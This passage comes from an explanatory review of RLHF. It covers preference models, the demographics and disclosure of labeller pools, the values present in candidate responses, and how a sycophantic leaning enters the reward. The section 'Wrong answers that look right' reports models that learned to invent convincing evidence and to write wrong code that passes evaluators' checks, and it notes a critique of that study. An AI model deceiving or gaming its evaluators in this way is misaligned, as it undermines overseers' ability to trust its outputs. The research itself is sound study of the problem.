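A stable preference can still produce a wrong reward model if training relies on a mistaken assumption about what the labeller was judging. When people compare clips of a robot or a game, they might judge what happened in each clip or how well the system acted. In the standard preference model, they judge what happened, and their chance of preferring a clip depends on the total reward collected in it.

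Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge decisions instead. They give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the better record so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. For a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, with no chance involved, they define

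regret = V\*(s₀) − (Σ r_t + V\*(s_T))

where Σ r_t is the sum of the rewards in the clip and V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state s onwards. Regret therefore measures how much the actions in the clip threw away, and is zero if every action was the best available. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 becomes σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

To compare the two models, the researchers taught people a simple game in which a delivery van earns money by reaching its destination and loses money by hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.69 for guessing. It also more often produced a van that drove nearly as well as possible when there were few labels, though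 both models did well with many.

Judging by outcomes can also discard information. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the alternative pays nothing. People who judge outcomes without error will rank the winning clip first, the safe one second and the losing one last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we cannot tell from their choices whether the gamble was worth taking. People who judge decisions will favour the gamble only if the prize exceeds 10.

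The distinction matters less for single answers from a language model. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same state and end the task, with no chance involved. A comparison between two complete answers meets these conditions if the conversation ends there. But conversations usually continue, and a clarifying question that gives the user little at first may lead to better advice later. Movva and colleagues found that labellers in HH-RLHF preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. This is consistent with labellers judging the immediate outcome, although they may simply have found the questions unnecessary.

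### What labellers believe the system can do

To judge a decision, a labeller has to assume something about what the system will do next. In Knox's model, the labeller assumes the system will act as well as possible. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with the labeller's own belief about how capable the system is. This belief matters because a fast route along a cliff may be the right choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver.

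The researchers tested the idea with pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The researchers recruited 259 participants but analysed only 46 per group, mainly because many did not pass the quality checks, and they counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

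One simulation varied both how often a system moved at random and how often the labeller believed it did. The system had to reach a goal near a cliff. When it moved at random half the time, it earned an average of −7.36 if the labeller knew this and −8.45 if the labeller thought it never moved at random. A system that never moved at random earned 7.92 with a labeller who knew this, but 3.47 with one who expected random moves half the time. But when the system moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a labeller who assumed it never did than with one who knew the true rate.

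Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage under idealised conditions, including error-free labels. If the labeller misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the labeller's error.

Neither study involved text, so the evidence from driving only makes it plausible that a labeller who thinks a chatbot is reliable would be more likely to let an unsourced figure pass than one who has just caught it inventing a reference.

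### Labellers under strain

Labellers' condition may also influence their choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading a lot about violence or abuse, come to prefer responses that offer immediate validation. If a fraction f of labels come from people in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by f · δ, however many labels the developer collects. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward difference goes from 0 to 0.12.

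These values are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and say they have no direct evidence of such an effect in preference labels. They offer a hypothesis and a plan to test it with 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. For each response, auditors would measure how soon it validates the user's feelings and how much validation it contains relative to advice or referrals. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be strong for distressed users and small for neutral questions.

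They have designed a pilot on three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, but have not run it. They say it would show only whether the measurements work. It could hardly show more, because GPT-4o rather than a person rated the newly generated comparisons used to train that model. Testing the cause would require either a controlled experiment or records of individual labellers, to see whether their preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material.

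### Wrong answers that look right

Sometimes labellers have a clear standard, such as whether an answer is correct, but lack the time or knowledge to apply it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF then teaches models to appear correct instead of being correct. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

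The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few judgements of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

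New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could run their own tests and had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how the results changed with training. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

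| | Answers (reward from similar arguments) | Answers (reward from Arena votes) | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved, change in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier.

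In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to serious bugs in the code. In the question-answering task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was correct. The model being trained was given the passage, but usually in a form so shortened that, by their calculation, 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They say they do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

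This objection is serious, and it makes the study weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In the question-answering task, the model often lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward was assigned without a way to check the answer. A competent developer would try to avoid both problems. The programming task avoided them, but its reward came from tests chosen to resemble human checking rather than from labellers' choices.

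The study is better evidence about the evaluators themselves. Even before the model had any RLHF, experienced evaluators with a financial incentive approved between 30% and 47% of its wrong outputs, and a fault in the reward model cannot explain those errors. The tasks were hard and the time was short, but paid labellers often work under similar limits. Hosking's crowdworkers also overlooked most of the errors in assertive responses.

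### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

Labellers may also fail to recognise good actions. In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton object to rewards based on human prejudgement, where a person decides how good an action is without seeing its consequences. They argue that a system trained on such rewards cannot discover better strategies that people fail to appreciate. For example, a chess program rewarded according to onlookers' opinions of each move would learn to avoid a brilliant sacrifice that they mistook for a blunder, whereas a program rewarded for winning could learn to play it.

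Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. People's reports also count if they come after the event, as when someone eats a cake and says whether the recipe worked. Most RLHF labellers are closer to someone who has only read the recipe and has to guess, since they compare two pieces of advice without following either.

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. This makes the argument less damaging, because a model is limited by what its labellers can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this with the classes P and NP in computer science, which are roughly the problems that a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number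 is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Christiano's contractors likewise taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without programming one.

Pooling labels can raise the limit further. If labellers choose the better response 60% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of 101 labellers will be right about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to many labels can similarly judge better than a typical labeller. But if a shared leaning causes 60% of labellers to choose the worse response, then by the same arithmetic the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

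Checking can also be difficult. A labeller may have to repeat most of the work to verify a long legal analysis, and the effects of medical advice may take months to appear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that some behaviour is too difficult for people to evaluate. It describes AI-written critiques that helped people find more bugs in code, but notes that people may then struggle to judge whether a critique is accurate. Wen's evaluators could read the passage and still made errors on more than 40% of questions before RLHF. The models did improve when Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, which suggests that the imitation of human judgement had limited them. This example is only tentative because the researchers' code had bugs.

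The ceiling therefore depends on the task. It matters least where a program can check the answer, or where pleasing people is much of the point, as with a poem. It is most troubling for advice that people can rate immediately but whose value only becomes clear later. A reward based on the ratings of Cheng's participants would favour the model that took their side in a quarrel, but a reward based on how the relationship stood a month later might not.

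## Who the labellers are and whose values their choices carry

When a question depends on values, such as how strictly to raise a child, giving labellers more time or expertise may not settle which answer is better, and the reward depends on whom the developers asked. Early developers of RLHF described their labellers in some detail, and most of what outsiders know about the labellers for commercial models still comes from those descriptions.

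### The pools that developers have described

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with about 5% from each of seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

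Two of OpenAI's earlier projects had different pools of labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of their labellers and found them more likely to be White and American. Nakano and colleagues (2021) used 56 contractors for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, but the five most active provided about half the data, so their tastes counted about as much as those of the other 51 combined.

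Anthropic also relied on a small core of labellers for its HH-RLHF data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report sending priority tasks to around 30 regular workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of this group's comparisons. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a review of what developers disclose, reports that Anthropic's labellers all lived in the United States, 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree.

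In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to hear from more people by recruiting 1,500 English speakers, who scored 68,371 responses in 8,011 conversations. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, the participants came from 75 countries through the recruitment site Prolific. Before chatting, they described their values and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Even so, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States.

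Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared it with the other two. The averages in the third row follow from their totals.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Average comparisons per labeller | about 1,470 | 18 | 65 |
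| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in balanced samples | none | 473 (UK, US) | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |

One labeller's habits can influence HH-RLHF much more than PRISM. A large pool is not necessarily representative, though, and even Community Alignment balances only part of its pool by age, gender and ethnicity.

### What the large laboratories no longer publish

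Companies have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families from five companies, up to August 2025, and graded how well they covered ten questions about objectives, labellers and data. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama scored well.

OpenAI gave no further information about its labellers with GPT-4 or later models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not give the number or backgrounds of the people who made them. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but did not make clear whether this included preference labels. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several outside platforms that manage its data workers, but not who the workers are. Alibaba disclosed nothing about how it selects labellers for Qwen.

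Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the developers' silence, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and agents, and the growing use of model-written data. In some of the newest documents, developers do not say whether or how they use human preference data. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of the labelling, mainly to poorer countries, but the companies do not discuss this in their own documents.

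More is known about the labelling market in 2026 than about the labellers. Lambert reports that data vendors cannot meet demand and tend to favour customers with large budgets or influential brands. Developers must book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, which suggests that specialists now do a good deal of the work. Pay rates are rarely published, but Zhang and colleagues report that Meta's Community Alignment project paid labellers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. Community Alignment is a research dataset, and the labels behind Meta's products may come from quite different people.

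For current commercial models, outsiders generally do not know how many people supplied the preference labels, where they live, what instructions they followed or how much their labels counted.

### How developers shape a pool

Developers decide where to advertise for labellers, which ones to keep, what to tell them and how to pay them. Any of these decisions can change the preferences that end up in the data.

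Screening has the most obvious effect on whose values the labels carry. Ouyang and colleagues tested how often applicants to label data for InstructGPT agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank responses, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for each. They also tested how well applicants answered delicate prompts. Because the law did not allow them to hire by demographic group, they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

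Such a cutoff can strongly favour applicants who think like the researchers. Suppose that half of all applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of items and the other half on 70%, perhaps because the two groups have different values. If passing required agreement on at least 75 of 100 items, about 91% of the first group would pass but only about 16% of the second. The first group would then make up about 85% of those who passed.

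Developers can also monitor agreement after hiring. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how Scale AI collected items on which several trusted labellers agreed, then mixed them into freelancers' ordinary work to estimate how reliable each freelancer was. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness when the answer is clear, but on matters of taste it can make a careful labeller with unusual preferences look careless.

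Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But it selected its MTurk workers partly for how much work they produced, and Bai and colleagues note that paying them by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Workers selected and paid this way may favour answers that are quick to assess, although nobody appears to have tested this.

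Instructions can determine which response a labeller chooses. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying these were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under priorities that the researchers did not hold. The dataset records these choices as the labellers' preferences, although the lean towards compliance came at least partly from the developer's instructions.

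The customers whose prompts OpenAI used were also a selected group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Labellers had to guess what a customer wanted the answer for.

InstructGPT's screening may have made little difference to broad judgements of quality. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without screening them, and this group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labellers. But only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model were requests for opinionated content, and 1.1% were requests for a moral judgement, so two groups could agree about most of this material and still differ sharply over religion or politics.

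### What representativeness would require

Whether it is wrong to select labellers who agree with the researchers depends on the labellers' role. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* works out how each possible role should affect recruitment and checking. It divides the role of supplying evidence in two, because evidence about facts requires different people from evidence about public opinion.

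| Labellers' role | Whom to recruit | How to check their labels | Need for a representative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | None |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether labellers agree with one another | None, though a varied pool may notice more kinds of harm |
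| Supply evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not treat disagreement as error | Usually strong |
| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Do not treat disagreement as error | Essential, because their authority rests on it |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row. If OpenAI used labellers to apply its own judgement to more cases than its researchers had time for, having labellers who resembled the researchers was an advantage. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as a search for evidence, since Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

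Many projects mix these roles in ways that undermine them. Labellers who are told only to choose the more harmless answer don't know whether to apply the company's standard, their community's or their own. They will probably apply different standards, and their disagreement will look like noise. Coyne also warns that a company might present its labellers as independent judges while selecting them for agreement with its staff. The company could then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little freedom to decide it.

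He recommends different procedures for different kinds of question. Designers could choose the model's tone, people with medical knowledge could check a dosage, and a sample of the public could say which words are offensive. For politically divisive questions, such as whether a model should take a side, he would give a representative group a binding say.

This is more convincing than asking for "diverse labellers", because it explains what the diversity is supposed to achieve. But somebody must still decide how much each procedure counts when they conflict, a hard problem that Coyne acknowledges. Binding authority would require a company to accept results it dislikes, and Chalkidis found no sign that the large developers had put such ideas into practice. The nearest example he cites is an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped write the principles for one of Anthropic's models.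 That model was less socially biased on many measures than one that followed principles written inside the company. However, an AI model applied the principles, so the experiment did not test a different pool of labellers.

### Values that the candidate responses leave out

Even a perfectly representative pool of labellers can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues investigated how much this matters by comparing what people prefer with what models write.

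The researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established custom, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, they offered four responses: one near each end of one of the dimensions, a balanced one, and the usual answer from the open model Llama 3.3.

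The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite response to each of 20 prompts in a local language. Zhang and colleagues gave a choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They excluded choices of the usual Llama answer. People's average scores centred on the balanced position, but every country had many people in each of the four combinations of values.

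The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge where the responses fell. In English, almost all the models' scores lay in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. This figure measures the overlap between two sets of average scores, so it does not mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers. The models leaned less towards that corner in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

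Some of the variation among people may be noise. Each person's position is based on about 14 choices across both dimensions, or fewer after the exclusions, so people with identical values would still have got somewhat different scores. The models' scores average over far more responses. But this noise would not explain why the models sat to one side of the average person.

This tilt limits what labellers can express. When a model wrote four candidate responses independently, a common practice among developers, Zhang and colleagues found that 60 to 80% of the sets contained no traditional response, or no survival-oriented one. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not reliably add the missing values, since it can phrase the same values in many ways.

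The mathematics of the reward model shows why this matters. In the toy reward from the beginning, q + b · t (quality plus a weighted trait), let t be 1 if a response expresses the value in question and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + b · (t(x, y₁) − t(x, y₂))

If both responses express the value, or neither does, the last term is zero and the loss does not depend on b. Only a mixed pair, in which one response expresses the value and the other does not, carries direct information about b. Without mixed pairs, a pool of religious traditionalists and a pool of secularists who judge quality the same way would produce the same data. The reward model will still score a traditional answer it is given later, but that score will come from what it learned elsewhere.

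The shortage is rarely total. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional response, and each response has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. About 8% of pairs would then contain one traditional response and one that is not. A large dataset would still have thousands of these pairs, though perhaps none on the topics where a value matters most.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. If no set contained only traditional responses, then by the same reasoning as above, at least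 30% of pairs would be mixed on traditional values.

To test whether this improves learning, they took prompts from PRISM and tried three sets of candidate responses: independent responses from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from one model. GPT-4o picked whichever response better fitted a chosen value, and they used these choices to steer two Llama models towards that value by four methods. All four methods largely failed with the independent responses, even those from 21 models. With the negatively correlated responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in around 70 to 90% of comparisons.

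The experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well, because the judge applied the same standard throughout. But GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn as clearly from human choices. Asking a model for diverse values can also produce responses that push a value where it doesn't belong. This may have happened in Community Alignment, where labellers rejected answers about sustainability mainly because the users had not asked about it.

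### Whether a reward resembles its labellers

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured the opinions favoured by seven open reward models and found them harder to predict from the labellers' outlook than people often assume. A model labelled mostly by graduates, for example, may not favour graduates' opinions.

Elle took 493 questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and had each reward model score every possible answer. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, turned these into a distribution of opinion:

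P(answer c) = exp(r(q, c)) / (exp(r(q, c₁)) + exp(r(q, c₂)) + …)

Here q is the question and c₁, c₂ and so on are the available answers. For each of 60 demographic groups, Elle calculated how far this distribution was from the group's actual answers. An alignment score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 the greatest possible mismatch.

The seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Alignment with people in general depended mainly on the model. On questions from PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

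This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for language models in 2023. As Chalkidis summarises their results, language models were closer to people with low incomes and moderate views before preference training, and resembled liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans after it. The reward models, which are supposed to drive that change, looked more like the language models before preference training.

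The education result calls for caution because the reward models agreed much less on how to rank education groups (a correlation of 0.42) than income groups (0.91). The measure may also favour groups whose members disagree with one another. If a reward model gives two answers the same score, its "opinion" is 50–50. A group that splits 55–45 then has an alignment score of 0.95, and a group that splits 90–10 has a score of 0.60, whichever answer it prefers. Reward models with weak preferences on survey questions would therefore seem closest to divided groups and furthest from groups whose members largely agree. This could help explain why people with more extreme views ranked so low.

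Elle also compared the reward models with survey respondents rather than with the people who labelled their training data. Comparing some of these models with their labellers would not make sense, because not all of the labels came from people. UltraRM, for example, learned partly from AI feedback.

The study still gives good reason to doubt that one can infer a reward's values from its labellers' demographics. Labellers may never have compared responses that differ in the relevant values, and the reward model starts from a language model that already leans towards some opinions. A developer could not easily correct the result by describing a group in the prompt, as Elle found no evidence that this steered reward models away from their social biases. Testing the reward itself is a safer way to find out what it favours.

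### Whether a different pool produces a different model

The most direct test would be to have two pools of labellers judge the same pairs of responses, train a model on each pool's labels, and compare the models. Community Alignment contains some of the data needed, including 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled. PLURAL comes close to this test but uses survey answers instead of labels.

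Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and kept only the questions about what people ought to do. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one response that the person would probably prefer to the other. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using these comparisons, compared with 89% using the original answers and 20% by guessing. The comparisons therefore kept much of the difference between countries.

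For each of the five countries, the researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on that country's comparisons. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on a separate study of culture that surveyed managers in 62 societies. Training on a country's data reduced the model's average distance from that country's cultural profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the distance by only 1.4 to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The improvement depended on the people behind the data as well as the additional training. When the researchers replaced the survey answers with the same amount of data from invented personas for India, the improvement was 7.0% instead of 18.1%.

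In blind comparisons, participants from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's responses as more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. The result was clear in India and Japan but not statistically significant in Brazil. This figure probably exaggerates the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the researchers selected the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most. They also asked participants what was typical of their country, not what they wanted, so a response could win by conforming to a stereotype.

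PLURAL shows that preference data from different populations can move the same model in different directions, but the five national models differed much less than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, kept 30%, so some of the loss came from the training method. Each country's data also contained different requests and responses, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the models came from people's choices and how much came from the material they chose between.

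A labeller pool may also influence a model's vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the word "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts, apparently because researchers were writing with AI models. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the habit came from labellers in Africa, noting that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the labelling process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain overused words. This supports the idea that labellers' choices can spread such words, but not that labellers from any particular country were responsible. In an earlier study, the same researchers found signs that people react differently to "delve" than to other overused words.

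The Nigerian explanation remains a conjecture. The only African nationality reported by the InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey was Zimbabwean. ChatGPT's labellers may have been different people, but OpenAI has not published the information needed to check.

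## How a leaning in the labels becomes part of the reward

Labellers' choices affect the language model only through the learned reward, which combines thousands of choices into one scoring rule for everyone. A leaning in the labels may keep its strength in the reward, or a few strong choices the other way may cancel it out. A trait that no labeller cared about may also earn reward because it often appeared in the better answer.

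### From a share of choices to a difference in reward

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and labellers compare a response that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. If 60% choose agreement, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices with a reward difference equal to the logarithm of the odds:

r(x, agree) − r(x, correct) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Putting 0.405 back into the logistic function gives 60%, so the fitting has neither strengthened nor weakened the preference. But although four in ten labellers chose the correction, agreement now gets the higher reward every time. The minority's choices are reflected only in how small the difference is, and a developer who just picks the top-scoring response from a batch ignores the size of the difference.

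Hardly anyone observes the 60% on a single pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, point out that open preference datasets usually contain each pair only once, with one verdict. They calculate that estimating a 60% preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 93 labels for that pair. Reward models instead pool evidence across pairs by giving similar scores to similar responses. If labellers prefer the agreeing response about 60% of the time across many comparable pairs, a score difference near 0.405 minimizes the loss. Pooling also extends the leaning to prompts that no labeller has seen.

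### The mixed-pair bias statistic

A prompt usually has many possible agreeing responses and many possible corrections, and labellers may feel differently about each combination. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* identifies the average that matters. Let y₁ be a response that agrees with the user's false belief and y₀ one that corrects it, each drawn from what the base model would write. For the Bradley–Terry model, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

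B(x) = E ln( P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) / P(y₀ ≻ y₁ | x) )

where E is the average over all such mixed pairs. In words, it is the labellers' average log-odds of choosing agreement. If they chose agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, it would be 0.405.

The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the corrections. By Theorem 4 of the paper, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' choices correctly, this gap is positive exactly when B(x) is positive. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. The fitted reward then reproduces every choice probability, so in each mixed pair r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) equals the log-odds of choosing y₁. The average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) over the mixed pairs is the reward gap, and the average log-odds is B(x), so the two are equal.

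A majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write any of ten agreeing responses, and has one way of correcting the user. Labellers choose nine of the agreeing responses over the correction by 60 to 40. The tenth endorses something plainly dangerous, and they reject it by 99 to 1. Then

B(x) = (9 × 0.405 + ln(1/99)) / 10 = (3.649 − 4.595) / 10 = −0.095

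Agreement wins nine of the ten match-ups and 54% of all choices, but its average reward is lower than the correction's because the logarithm gives lopsided choices a great deal of weight. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while lowering it from 10% to 1% subtracts 2.4. The paper proves that agreement can win any share of the choices short of 100% and still have the lower average reward.

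The result is also fragile. If labellers rejected the dangerous response by 95 to 5 instead of 99 to 1, the statistic would be +0.07, and one label per pair would not be enough to distinguish the two cases. The reward can reflect the leaning even when the gap is negative. Nine of the ten agreeing responses still score higher than the correction, so the labellers' liking for agreement determines the order of most pairs for this prompt.

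### When no single scale fits the choices

Theorem 4 requires choices that fit on one scale, but people's choices can be circular, perhaps because they judge one pair by its tone and the next by its accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an example in which responses a and b agree with the user and c and d correct the user. Labellers choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. No set of scores can rank all three pairs correctly. The statistic is +0.316, mainly because labellers choose b over d so often, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.066. The base model writes b and c much more often than d, so the fit depends heavily on the comparison between b and c, where labellers prefer the correction.

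Theorem 5 limits how much damage a poor fit can do. Let ε be the average difference, on mixed pairs, between the labellers' true choice probabilities and the ones the reward model predicts, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the divisor is 0.09. With a statistic of 0.405, the theorem then guarantees a positive gap if the predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average. The allowable error shrinks quickly as choices become more one-sided. In the circular example, where the probability is 98%, the guarantee is lost at an average error of just over 0.6 points. Developers who have one label per pair can rarely measure ε, so the theorem is more useful for understanding when a leaning should carry over than for checking a particular reward model.

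### The credit problem

A label records which response won, but not why. Liu and colleagues study how this affects a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of them. Fitting the reward then amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only their combined effect.

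In a toy case with two features, quality and formatting, the better response in every training pair is also the one with headings and lists. Labellers care only about quality and choose the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. A reward that attributes the whole difference to quality fits the data perfectly, but so does one that attributes it all to formatting. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with both weights at zero and divides the difference according to how large each feature's values are in the model's representation. If they are equally large, each feature gets 0.5. If the values for formatting are twice as large, formatting gets 0.8 and quality gets 0.2, because larger values lead to a larger weight and are then multiplied by it.

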